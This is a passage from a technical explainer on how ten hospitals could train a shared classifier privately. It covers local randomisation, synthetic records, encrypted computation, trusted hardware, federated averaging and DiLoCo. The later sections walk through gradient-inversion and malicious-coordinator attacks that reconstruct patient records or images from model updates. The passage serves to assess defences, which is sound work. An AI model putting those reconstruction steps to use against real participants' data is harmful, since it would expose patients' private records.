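Let each person report the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Setting this ratio equal to e^ε gives

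p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, people tell the truth 73.1% of the time. The collector receives too many wrong answers to take the reports at face value, but knows how often they are wrong:

reported share = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · true share.

If 30% of people would truthfully say yes, about 40.8% of the reports are yes, and solving for the true share recovers the 30%. This step also magnifies random error. With n reports, the random flips give the reported share a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which the collector has to divide by 2p − 1, or 0.46 at ε = 1. With 10,000 reports, the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points before the division and about 1 percentage point after it.

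A trusted curator, who sees the true answers and adds noise only to the total, gets a much more accurate result. One person can change the number of yeses by at most one, so the curator can satisfy ε = 1 by adding one random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose standard deviation is about 1.4 people. In a survey of 10,000 people, that is an error of 0.014 percentage points, nearly 70 times smaller than the error from randomised reports. The curator's error falls as 1/n, while the error from randomised reports falls only as 1/√n. A survey without a curator would need about 46 million people to be as precise as a curator with 10,000.

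An error of one point on one question may be harmless, but a training record holds answers to thousands of questions, and the error grows when they share one privacy budget. Suppose that each of 10,000 records has 100 yes-or-no attributes and that ε = 1 must cover them all. If people randomise every attribute with ε = 0.01, the error on each share is 100 percentage points, which makes the estimates useless. If each person instead answers one question chosen at random, only 100 people answer each question, and the error is about 10 points. If the curator splits the same budget across all 100 questions, the error is only 1.4 points.

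Training also depends on combinations of attributes, which randomisation distorts more. Randomising two yes-or-no attributes at ε = 1 each leaves only 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the statistical association between them, and each further attribute in a combination weakens the signal again. The method fails for images. With ε = 1 for a whole image of 256 by 256 black-or-white pixels, each of the 65,536 pixels would be reported correctly only 50.0004% of the time.

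The hospitals could randomise only the diagnosis and send the image unchanged. With ten diagnoses and ε = 1, the true label would be sent 23% of the time, and the image would have no protection. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) criticises guarantees of this kind because they cover only a small part of the data and leave other private facts out of the budget. It also notes that the reported ε for the same federated algorithm can change by an order of magnitude, depending on whether the analyst counts what each user sends or only the models that the server releases. A report of ε = 1 is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies who could see what.

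Patients already let their hospital read their records, so the hospital can act as curator and add noise to totals or to a model. Randomising each record separately suits people who trust nobody with the original records. Google's Chrome browser has used this method to collect statistics on home pages, and Apple has used it to learn which emoji people use.

Local randomisation that is too strong for the task gives visibly bad results, such as estimated shares below 0% or above 100%, or classifiers that perform no better than guessing. Privacy loss is harder to notice. If a phone answers the same question every day with fresh randomness, the collector can average out the noise, and each report adds its own ε to the total privacy loss. The method suits a few simple questions put to millions of people, and the hospitals should not use it for images.

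### Synthetic records

In a third approach, a hospital trains a generative model on its records and sends artificial records drawn from that model. For images, this is usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. If the hospital generates images for one diagnosis at a time, that diagnosis serves as their label, and the coordinator can train on them as it would on real images. Traffic is the same as for plain pooling if each hospital sends as many artificial images as it has real ones.

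Without formal protection, the artificial images can be nearly as useful as real ones. Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, generated chest scans with and without pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Their program compresses each real scan into 512 numbers, estimates how those numbers are distributed for each class, draws new sets of numbers and turns them back into images. It discards any set that lies too close to a real patient's. Classifiers trained on 38,000 artificial images reached an AUC of 0.862 on real test scans, against 0.872 for classifiers trained on real images. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.)

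To get that result, Thalhammer and colleagues first trained their generator on 200,000 scan images from 934 other patients, then applied it to the data that stood in for a hospital's own. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of generator with only ten images per class. On retinal scans with four classes, classifiers trained on the artificial images scored near random guessing, even when the generators had trained without privacy noise. In a separate test with handwritten digits, all three kinds received a single example of the digit 0 and concentrated their output around it. Each of the ten hospitals has about ten images of its rarest disease, so artificial images of that disease could be useless for training and still reveal information about the patients.

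Many developers defend synthetic data by showing that its records are no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compared this test with membership inference attacks on tables of census and bank records. In seven of nine set-ups with older generators, every synthetic dataset passed the test, yet the attack succeeded on many of the records. Every dataset from newer diffusion models also passed, but an attacker with access to the model identified more than 20% of the tested training records with no false positives.

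A distance test can miss a leak, as one record in the study by Yao and colleagues shows. In a US census sample of 48,842 people, only one has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The generator produced that value in 92% of its datasets when the person was in the training data, and never when they were left out. Anyone who sees the value in the synthetic data can therefore infer that the person was in the training data. The distance test misses this because country is only one of 15 columns, and the rows containing the value are not the closest to the real person. The medical counterpart would be an unusual implant that appears in only one patient's scans.

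Thalhammer and colleagues also checked their images for copies and found none, and they state that their filter gives no formal guarantee. Given Yao and colleagues' results, that check rules out copying but provides little evidence about whether a particular record was in the training data. Distance tests remain in use partly because strong attacks take a lot of computation. For their strongest attack on the older generators, Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 imitation generators per targeted record. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) calls such attacks practically infeasible for a company that publishes data from billions of records every week, but a hospital that releases one dataset can run them on a sample of its rarest patients.

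The hospital can provide the missing guarantee by building differential privacy into the generation. Anything computed from a protected generator has the same ε, so drawing a million images from it is as safe as drawing ten. *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, groups them by where they add noise. Some add it to summary statistics of the private images and fit a generator to those. Many add it during training, much as one can add noise to model updates. Private Evolution uses a public generator without training it on the private images. The generator proposes images, each private image counts as a vote for the proposal most like it, and the hospital adds noise to the vote counts. The generator then makes variations of the winners, and the cycle repeats. PATE-GAN also uses noisy votes, which come from several models.

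The noise has to cover every step that uses private data. In Thalhammer and colleagues' design, for example, a privately trained diffusion model would protect the scans used to train it, but not the hospital's own scans, which enter later, when the program estimates the distribution of the 512 numbers.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. Nagesh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts*, extracted key phrases from medical records under differential privacy and asked a language model to write artificial records around them. A classifier for heart conditions reached 71.6% at ε = 6, against 76.0% when it trained on a similar number of real records. Since guessing gives 50%, the artificial records kept about five-sixths of the improvement over guessing. On Wikipedia summaries with 14 topics, the same method reached 77.9% against 97.0%. In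 *FedDP-PALD* (2026), private artificial medical data lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the comparison, and one classifier trained on them caught every positive case but also flagged 37% of the negative ones. In *SynthTextEval* (2025), artificial documents made without differential privacy trained better classifiers than those made at ε = 8 but leaked more personal details.

Published accuracies may be somewhat too high. *DPImageBench* reports that five of the 12 image methods it compared had tuned their classifiers on the same test set that they used to report accuracy. A generator can also score well on privacy by learning very little. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) found that differentially private generators of tables did well on privacy but produced data that a classifier could easily distinguish from real data, and suggested that they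 may have missed the structure of the original.

A hospital can detect poor synthetic data by training a classifier on them and testing it on real patients. It needs to score each diagnosis separately, because a good average can hide a failure on the rarest one. It can find leaks only by attempting an attack. Synthetic data are a good choice when recipients want to explore the data, build software or answer questions that nobody has thought of yet. With a privacy guarantee, they work best where records are plentiful and a public generator already makes similar images. Neither condition holds for the hospitals' rare disease, and ε = 6 would in any case exceed their limit of 2.

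### Pooling records that the coordinator cannot read

Cryptography and special processors allow a coordinator to train on real records without seeing them. They protect the training inputs, but a classifier trained on encrypted images can leak its training data as easily as one trained on plain images. To meet the hospitals' limit of ε ≤ 2, the training program also has to add noise before it releases anything. Because the program handles the pooled data, it can add as little noise as a trusted curator would, without anyone having to act as curator.

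Homomorphic encryption lets anyone add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, and the key holder can then decrypt the correct result. The hospitals should split the key among themselves, because a hospital with the whole key could read everyone's images with the coordinator's help. Each operation adds a little error to the encrypted numbers, so the coordinator must periodically refresh them, which is slow. Ma and colleagues list the main drawbacks as heavy computation, encrypted files larger than the originals, and extra messages for sharing keys.

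Graphics processors have made training on encrypted data feasible for small tasks. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) reports training a network on encrypted handwritten digits, with ten passes over 4,800 images, in 2,967 seconds. The network reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% for the same training without encryption. Over 100 training steps, the graphics processor was about 49 times as fast as Mihara's program on an ordinary processor. At the graphics processor's speed, ten passes over the hospitals' 100,000 images would take 17 hours if each image had 784 pixels, like the digits. A 100 kB image file is about 130 times as large, so training would take three months even if the time grew only in proportion to file size. An 11-million-parameter classifier would probably take much longer.

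Secret sharing splits each number into random pieces and sends them to different servers. To share a blood pressure of 140 between two servers, a hospital could send 6,325 to one and 3,815 to the other. Together they make 10,140, and dropping the ten thousand leaves 140, but either piece alone is a random number. Each server can add up its own pieces, and when the servers combine their totals they get the correct sum. Multiplying requires the servers to exchange messages, and training a network takes billions of multiplications. In *Federated Inference* (2026), one secret-sharing package took about 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary software to run a trained model, not counting network delay. If training slowed by the same factor, a one-day job would take between seven weeks and six and a half months.

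With either technique, the hospitals notice immediately if the computation or traffic is excessive, because the training doesn't finish, but they would not notice collusion. If all the servers that hold pieces of the data, or all the holders of parts of a key, work together, they can read everything without leaving a trace. The hospitals expect the coordinator and up to two hospitals to collude, so two servers are not enough. Each of the ten hospitals could run a server, so that all ten would have to collude to read the data. A server that breaks the protocol could still corrupt the result unless the hospitals add further checks, which increase the overhead. Encrypted computation is worth the overhead for sums, simple statistics and small models, especially when the parties have opposing interests and no third party they trust.

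Trusted hardware is much faster. It is a processor that isolates a program from the owner of the machine and can prove which program is running. The slowdown is usually a few percent, because the processor works on ordinary numbers and encrypts them only when they leave the chip for main memory. The hospitals would use it as follows:

1. They agree on a training program and inspect its code.
2. The coordinator starts the program in an isolated part of the machine.
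3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
4. Each hospital compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected, and then sends its images in a form that only the isolated program can decrypt.
5. The program trains the classifier, adds the agreed noise and releases only the result.

The hospitals still have to trust the chip maker, its internal software and the cryptography, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used version. The design guards against attacks by the cloud company through the software that manages the machine, but trusts the company not to tamper with the hardware. It also protects only the environment the program runs in, so it would not stop the training program from writing patients' images into a log.

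*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two tampering attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which place a small device between the memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and infers secrets from its patterns. Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. Both work because current processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeats. Fixing this requires new hardware.

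The attacks require someone to install the device in the machine, which is harder in a guarded data centre than in a coordinator's own server room. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) therefore addresses how to assure users that a protected machine really runs in a data centre. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that needs no physical access and extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

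The hospitals may not notice if trusted hardware is broken. An attacker who has stolen the signing key can produce a valid-looking proof for an unprotected machine, and the hospitals would send it their images. They would learn of the break from published research or from the chip maker withdrawing its approval of a processor, so someone has to follow both. Trusted hardware is the only method here that could plausibly train the hospitals' classifier on all 100,000 real images within days. They could choose it if they trust the chip maker and place the machine with a data-centre company independent of the coordinator. If the coordinator can open the server's case, the hospitals should keep their images on their own sites.

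## Sharing models: how averaging works and what it costs to send

If the hospitals keep their images on their own sites, they can share models instead. The simplest form copies ordinary training step by step.

### From shared gradients to averaged models

In synchronous gradient sharing, every hospital holds the same classifier, and each training step needs one round of exchange:

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters w to all hospitals.
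2. Hospital k computes the average gradient gₖ over its nₖ images and sends it back.
3. The coordinator waits for every gradient, weights each by that hospital's share of all n images, and takes one step of size η, the learning rate:

w_new = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ.

The weighted average equals the gradient on the pooled images, so the classifier learns exactly what it would learn from pooled data in one large batch. But every step requires an exchange, and training takes thousands of steps.

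Federated averaging saves exchanges by letting each hospital take several steps on its own images first. The hospital then sends its new parameters wₖ, and the coordinator averages them with the same weights:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ.

Suppose two hospitals train a model with a single parameter w. Hospital A has 7,500 images and the loss ½(w − 2)², which is lowest at 2. Hospital B has 2,500 images and the loss ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.5. The gradients are −2 and −10, their average weighted by number of images is −4, and gradient sharing moves w to 2. If each hospital takes the step itself and sends its model instead, they reach 1 and 5, and the weighted average is again 2. If each takes a second step before sending, they reach 1.5 and 7.5, which average to 3. The pooled loss is lowest at 4, so the second step brings the model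 closer to the minimum without any extra traffic.

Researchers had already averaged separately trained models inside data centres. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) adapted the idea to phones and named it federated learning. The Google team simulated 100 phones, each with 600 handwritten digits, and let ten phones take part in each round. Gradient sharing needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while federated averaging needed 20 when each phone made five passes over its data in batches of ten.

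Averaging works only if the models start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random parameters, and the result was far worse than either. When both started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. The hospitals therefore need to use the same classifier design and start each round from the same downloaded parameters.

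### Keeping data at home need not save traffic

Over 100 rounds, each hospital uploads and downloads a total of 8.8 GB, nearly nine times the size of its images. If a hospital goes through its 10,000 images once per round in batches of 50, it takes 200 steps per round and 20,000 in total. Sharing gradients after every step would increase the traffic to 1.76 TB.

McMahan and colleagues recommended their method for data that are private or large compared with the model. The hospitals' images meet only the first condition. Text on a phone is also much smaller than the model. In the team's largest experiment, each simulated phone held at most 5,000 words, roughly 30 kB, while the model had almost five million parameters, or 20 MB. A phone that took part in a round downloaded and uploaded the model, which added up to over a thousand times the size of its text. The scheme was still practical because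 only 200 of more than 500,000 phones took part in each round and training took 35 rounds, so most phones never sent anything.

The hospitals' 8.8 GB fits within their 10 GB limit, so they can accept the extra traffic to keep the images on site. However, the updates can still reveal something about the patients.

### Ways to send less

Four techniques reduce the traffic, and the hospitals can combine them.

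| Change | Traffic per hospital, both directions | Main risk to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None: full model, 100 rounds | 8.8 GB | — |
| 20 rounds with five times as many local steps | 1.8 GB | Local models pull apart |
| Upload only the largest 1% of changes | 0.2 to 1 GB | Small changes arrive late |
| 4 bits per number instead of 32 | 1.1 GB | Rounding errors |
| Train only small adapters | about 0.3 GB | The adapters may be too limited for the task |

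Taking more local steps is the easiest option, but it only helps up to a point. McMahan and colleagues found that, for some models, very many local passes made accuracy level off or training diverge. They suggested reducing the local work in the later stages of training.

Sparsification sends only the largest changes. One per cent of 11 million changes is 110,000 numbers, and each needs four bytes for its value and four for its position, so an upload shrinks from 44 MB to 0.88 MB. The download shrinks less, because the combined update can have up to ten times as many entries as each upload if the ten hospitals pick different positions. Participants usually store the changes they left out and add them to the next round's, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. The delay can slow training, especially when many small changes together matter as much as a few large ones.

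Quantisation rounds each number to fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested it in a Google system that trains language models across distant data centres. With a model of two billion parameters, rounding the updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss on held-out data by 0.09%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. At 4 bits, the average score on text tests hardly moved, from 55.4 to 55.3, but the average on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4, and one test caused over half of that drop. The hospitals could try 4 bits, but they should check each diagnosis separately. They would also have to send changes to the parameters in both directions, because rounding the full parameters is riskier than rounding a small change.

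Adapters suit hospitals that start from a pretrained network. Each hospital freezes that network and trains only a small addition to it. A 512 × 512 table of weights has 262,144 parameters. An adapter can represent the change to that table as the product of a 512 × 8 table and an 8 × 512 table, which together have 8,192 parameters, or one thirty-second as many. If the update to every layer shrank by that factor, a message would take 1.4 MB. The loss of accuracy depends on how well the pretrained network suits the task. An adapter of this size may be enough to add a new diagnosis to a network pretrained on X-rays, but too small for one pretrained only on holiday photos.

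### Why local models drift apart

Extra local steps only helped in the two-hospital example, but they can pull the model away from the pooled optimum when the hospitals' losses differ in steepness as well as in where they are lowest. Suppose hospital B's loss is three times as steep, 1.5(w − 10)². The pooled loss is now lowest at w = 6. With one local step per round, training settles at 6. With ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it settles at about 4.7. If both hospitals train until they are finished, they reach 2 and 10 in every round, and the weighted average stays at 4 because it doesn't account for B's patients suffering more from a poor fit.

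This effect is called client drift. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange*, a 2026 paper, cites a proof that it persists even without random sampling, when every client takes part and computes its gradients on all its data, as in the example.

With drift, accuracy typically rises fast in the early rounds, then levels off below the pooled baseline. It may also jump up and down between rounds. A classifier can improve on a hospital's own patients during local training, then get worse on them each time the models are averaged. If accuracy starts rising again when the hospitals take fewer local steps, drift was probably limiting it.

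The harm from drift depends on the data. When McMahan and colleagues gave most phones images of only two digits, the best setting of federated averaging needed 173 rounds against 483 for gradient sharing, a 2.8-fold reduction compared with 35-fold on shuffled data. Some settings of federated averaging were slower than gradient sharing. But when they split Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, giving each client one character's lines, federated averaging cut the rounds from 3,906 to 41, a much larger reduction than the drop from 2,488 to 192 on shuffled lines. They suspected that long local training was especially useful there because a few roles had a lot of text.

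### Corrections for drift

FedProx, a popular correction, adds a penalty to each hospital's loss for moving away from the round's starting point. Jung writes the penalty as the squared distance from that point, divided by a constant that acts like a learning rate. In the example with the steeper loss, a penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance moves the final result from 4 to about 5.6, even if both hospitals train to the end in every round. But starting from 0, training needs 28 rounds to get within 0.1 of that result, because the penalty also slows useful movement.

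SCAFFOLD corrects the direction instead. Each hospital remembers its own average gradient from the previous round, cₖ, and receives the average over all hospitals, c. At every local step it follows

g − cₖ + c

instead of its own gradient g. At w = 6, hospital A's gradient is 4 and B's is −12, and their weighted average is 0. After the correction, both hospitals stay at 6, which is the right answer. In theory, SCAFFOLD's speed does not depend on how much the data differ.

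In deep networks, SCAFFOLD usually fails to beat plain averaging. Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, trace this to sharpness, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. SCAFFOLD relies on gradients from the previous round, and high sharpness makes them outdated. Its guarantee holds only if sharpness stays below a limit that shrinks as the number of local steps grows. But in their experiments, sharpness rose during training to a level that depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly on the number of local steps. As sharpness rose, so did SCAFFOLD's error in estimating the common gradient. They used small networks and 5,000 images split among eight clients, so the explanation still needs testing at larger scale.

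FedProx did better than averaging in other comparisons, though by very different margins. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. FedProx reduced perplexity by 19% to 34% compared with federated averaging, and the gain was largest where the data differed most. SCAFFOLD was slightly worse than averaging where the data differed least and 18% better where they differed most. In *FedOAED* (2025), FedProx reached 45.6% accuracy on one uneven split of CIFAR-10, against 42.4% for averaging, but the two were within 0.1 points on a set of clothing images.

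Average performance can also hide poor results for some clients. *FedeRage* (2026) reports that SCAFFOLD did adequately overall but performed much worse for the three clients that took part least often. For the ten hospitals, SCAFFOLD's usual form would also double the traffic to 17.6 GB, because it sends a correction as large as the model along with the model. FedProx adds no traffic, so after trying plain averaging with few local steps, the hospitals should try FedProx before SCAFFOLD.

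### Averaging without a coordinator

The hospitals can also do without a coordinator. In peer-to-peer averaging, often called gossip, each hospital trains locally, exchanges models with a few neighbours and replaces its own model with a weighted mix:

wᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · wⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that hospital i gives to hospital j's model. Lui and colleagues give the usual conditions under which all copies converge to a common best model. The weights must sum to one for every sender and every receiver, the network must connect everybody, and the loss must be well behaved, for example convex, meaning that it has a single valley. Neural networks do not meet this last condition, so for them the result is a guide only.

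Suppose four hospitals hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 and mix them in pairs. The first two average their values and so do the last two, which leaves 2, 2, 10 and 10. If each hospital then averages with one from the other pair, all four hold 6, the exact average. Random pairs take longer. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), one round of random pairing among M participants multiplies the expected squared distance from the average by (M − 2)/(2(M − 1)). With ten hospitals the factor is 44%, so six rounds bring the expected squared distance below 1% of its starting value.

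One pairing per training round uses as much traffic as a coordinator would, but six per round use 53 GB per hospital over 100 rounds. Ring all-reduce gives the exact average with less traffic than six pairings. The hospitals cut the model into ten slices and pass partial sums around a ring, so each hospital sends and receives 1.8 times the model's size per round, or 15.8 GB in total. That still exceeds the 10 GB limit unless the hospitals compress their messages. One broken link can also stop the whole round, whereas a failed gossip exchange only leaves the models a little further apart. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, made the numbers of local steps and neighbour exchanges separate settings, so participants can balance them according to whether computing or sending uses more resources.

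### Updates that arrive late

In synchronous methods, each round takes as long as the slowest participant needs. If nine hospitals finish a round in ten minutes and the tenth takes an hour, nine computers sit idle for 50 minutes. An asynchronous coordinator updates the shared model whenever a participant's update arrives. But the slow hospital's update is then based on an old version of the model, and fast hospitals influence the result more often.

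Jung bounds how much delay can slow training. Suppose each synchronous update multiplies every model's distance from the solution by at most κ, and no message is more than B updates old. After t updates, the remaining error is at most κ^(t/(2B+1)) times the original. With κ = 0.9 and no delay, the error falls tenfold within 22 updates. With B = 2, the bound guarantees this only after 110 updates. Training may go faster than the bound, but the bound holds only if every update brings the models closer to the solution, which nobody can promise for a deep network.

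### Training large language models over slow links

Developers of large language models use the same ideas for a different reason. Ordinary training on many chips shares gradients at every step, so it needs extremely fast connections and stops when one machine fails. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each group of chips, called a learner, train alone for many steps. It then averages the learners' parameter changes, treats the average as a gradient and applies it with momentum, so part of each earlier change carries over into the next.

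Decoupled DiLoCo, the April 2026 version, also removes the waiting. Its experiments usually used eight learners and split the model into 24 fragments. At each step, the learners send one fragment to a central program, the syncer, while they continue training, so they send the whole model once every 24 steps. The syncer can proceed with as few as one learner's update, but waits briefly for others if time allows. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.

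The learners' updates were almost perpendicular to each other, so a plain average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. For most of the model, the team instead had the syncer average the updates' lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

In a simulation of training a five-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step, Decoupled DiLoCo needed much less bandwidth than ordinary training. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit updates.

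| Model and training data | Tests | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | text | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| | images | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | text | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| | images | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| | images | 58.7 | 58.8 |

The developers conclude that their method matches ordinary training. It does on text, but it scored lower on nearly every image test in the two shorter runs. The gap disappeared in the longer run, which fits their observation that the method does better with more training data.

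*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The developers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since a serious project would reserve faster links for ordinary training. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes DiLoCoX, a variant whose developers trained a 107-billion-parameter model over links of one gigabit per second. Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Data Center Richness, a trade newsletter, predicts that such methods will supplement the largest clusters without replacing them.

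Privacy is rarely the aim of these runs. Participants usually share computing power and train on public text or on data that one company owns, and the company can shuffle the data so that every learner gets a similar mix. Drift is then much milder than between a cancer centre and a children's hospital, so the accuracy in the table is weak evidence of what the ten hospitals would achieve with 24 local steps per round.

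## Sharing models: what updates reveal and how to protect them

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a hospital's images from its model update, even though the update contains only values computed from them. Researchers disagree about how often this works outside the laboratory.

### Reading a record out of a gradient

In the linear model at the start, a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 140 produced the gradient (30, 70), which gave away the record up to an unknown scaling factor. Most layers of a neural network give away the factor too, because they have a bias, a number that each neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. For a neuron with output z = w·x + b and loss L, the gradients are

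∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input x. In the example, the bias gradient equals the prediction error, 0.5, so the input is (30, 70)/0.5 = (60, 140).

Training on a batch adds together the gradients of several patients. Suppose the batch also contains a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120 and an error of 0.25. The weight gradients now add up to (40, 100) and the bias gradients to 0.75, so the division gives an age of 53 and a blood pressure of 133. Neither patient has these values, but they look plausible, and the attacker has no obvious way to tell that they are wrong.

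The blurring does not affect every neuron. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative outputs to zero, and a neuron at zero for a patient contributes no gradient for that patient. If only one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that patient's record exactly. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that exploit such patterns to recover batches of up to 200 records without breaking the protocol. These attacks need more input features than records, which is usually the case for images but rarely for tables.

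The division works on fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input. An image classifier usually has such a layer only at the end, so the division recovers only the features that earlier layers extracted from the image, and an attacker has to search for the pixels.

### Searching for an image that fits

The coordinator knows the classifier it sent out and the gradient that came back. It can then proceed as follows:

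1. Infer the diagnosis from the gradient of the last layer, which often reveals it directly.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient that this image would have produced.
4. Change the pixels slightly so that the computed gradient moves closer to the hospital's, with a penalty for grainy pictures.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically about 10,000 times.

This is optimisation-based gradient inversion. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the attack's error, one term of which grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes a search problem with a single valley, which is not the case for real networks, but the paper's experiments also show worse reconstructions for larger batches and images. Trained classifiers are harder to attack than untrained ones because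 the gradients of different images become more alike during training, so the hospitals are most exposed in the first rounds.

Local steps further obscure the data behind an update. After a single step, the coordinator can recover the gradient by dividing the change in the parameters by the learning rate. A hospital that takes 200 steps per round sends only their combined effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so the hospital's update of 11 million numbers is smaller than 74 such images. It cannot determine every pixel of 10,000 images, though it may still reveal a few of them. Guo and colleagues found that federated averaging with several local steps resists this attack without additional defences.

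### How likely is reconstruction in practice?

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues conclude in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that a semi-honest coordinator is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned classifiers. They made reconstruction easier by giving the attacker the correct labels and an update from a single local step, usually on a single image. They used photos from CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (224 by 224).

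| Network | Images | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, "pre-activation" version | CIFAR-10, batches of 16 | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, original version | CIFAR-10, batches of 16 | Nothing meaningful |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to small images | CIFAR-10 | Accurate copies |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | Almost pure noise |
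| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, one image | Faint colours at most |

Small design choices decided the outcome. The two versions of ResNet-18 are the same size but differ in whether a normalisation step comes before or after each main computation. This step rescales a layer's numbers using the mean and spread of the current batch. When Valadi and colleagues replaced the batch's mean and spread with fixed values, the original version became vulnerable too.

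Normalisation also creates a leak. Participants often send the coordinator a running mean, which is 90% the old value and 10% the mean of the latest batch. If the coordinator sent out 2.0 and gets back 2.1, the batch mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. Valadi and colleagues used this to strengthen their attack, so their failures occurred even with this extra information. The calculation is exact only after a single local step.

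Their evidence is thinner for large images, which matter most. They attacked one target image per setting, which they had selected on Swin-T, and judged success partly by eye. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the partial success on Swin-T scored 0.387 and the failure on ConvNeXt-T scored 0.343. They also devised a test that needs little computation to check whether the gradient guides the search. The test moves in a straight line from noise to the true image and checks at each step whether a random direction would improve the match more than the gradient would. For three networks that locate objects in photos, the random direction was better in 88% to 97% of the trials during normal training, so the gradient did not guide the attacker. At ImageNet size, however, the test could not distinguish vulnerable networks from resistant ones.

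The result also doesn't cover attackers who have learned what the images look like. Valadi and colleagues mention GradViT, an attack that uses a pretrained network to help reconstruct 224-by-224 images from the kind of network that withstood attack in their own tests. The coordinator of a hospital project could probably obtain public X-rays to guide a similar attack.

The study is only partly reassuring for the ten hospitals. One of the two versions of ResNet-18 leaked, and that network has about 11 million parameters, the same size as the hospitals' classifier. Valadi and colleagues also warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the vulnerable ones.

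In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the local models might contain sensitive information that another party could extract, and the project was not extended. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to projects that assess their specific risks. Their own experiments covered only images, whereas the pilot used tables of patient data.

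### A coordinator that alters the model

Diana and colleagues attacked tabular data using a malicious coordinator. The coordinator sends the participants a fully connected network with rigged parameters, and each participant returns the gradient over all its records.

For example, suppose three patients are 30, 50 and 70 years old. The coordinator sets one neuron to respond only to patients over 40 and another only to patients over 60. The first neuron's gradient then comes from the patients aged 50 and 70, and the second's from the patient aged 70. The coordinator corrects for how strongly each neuron affects the output, then subtracts the second gradient from the first, which leaves only the 50-year-old's contribution. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives every feature in that patient's record.

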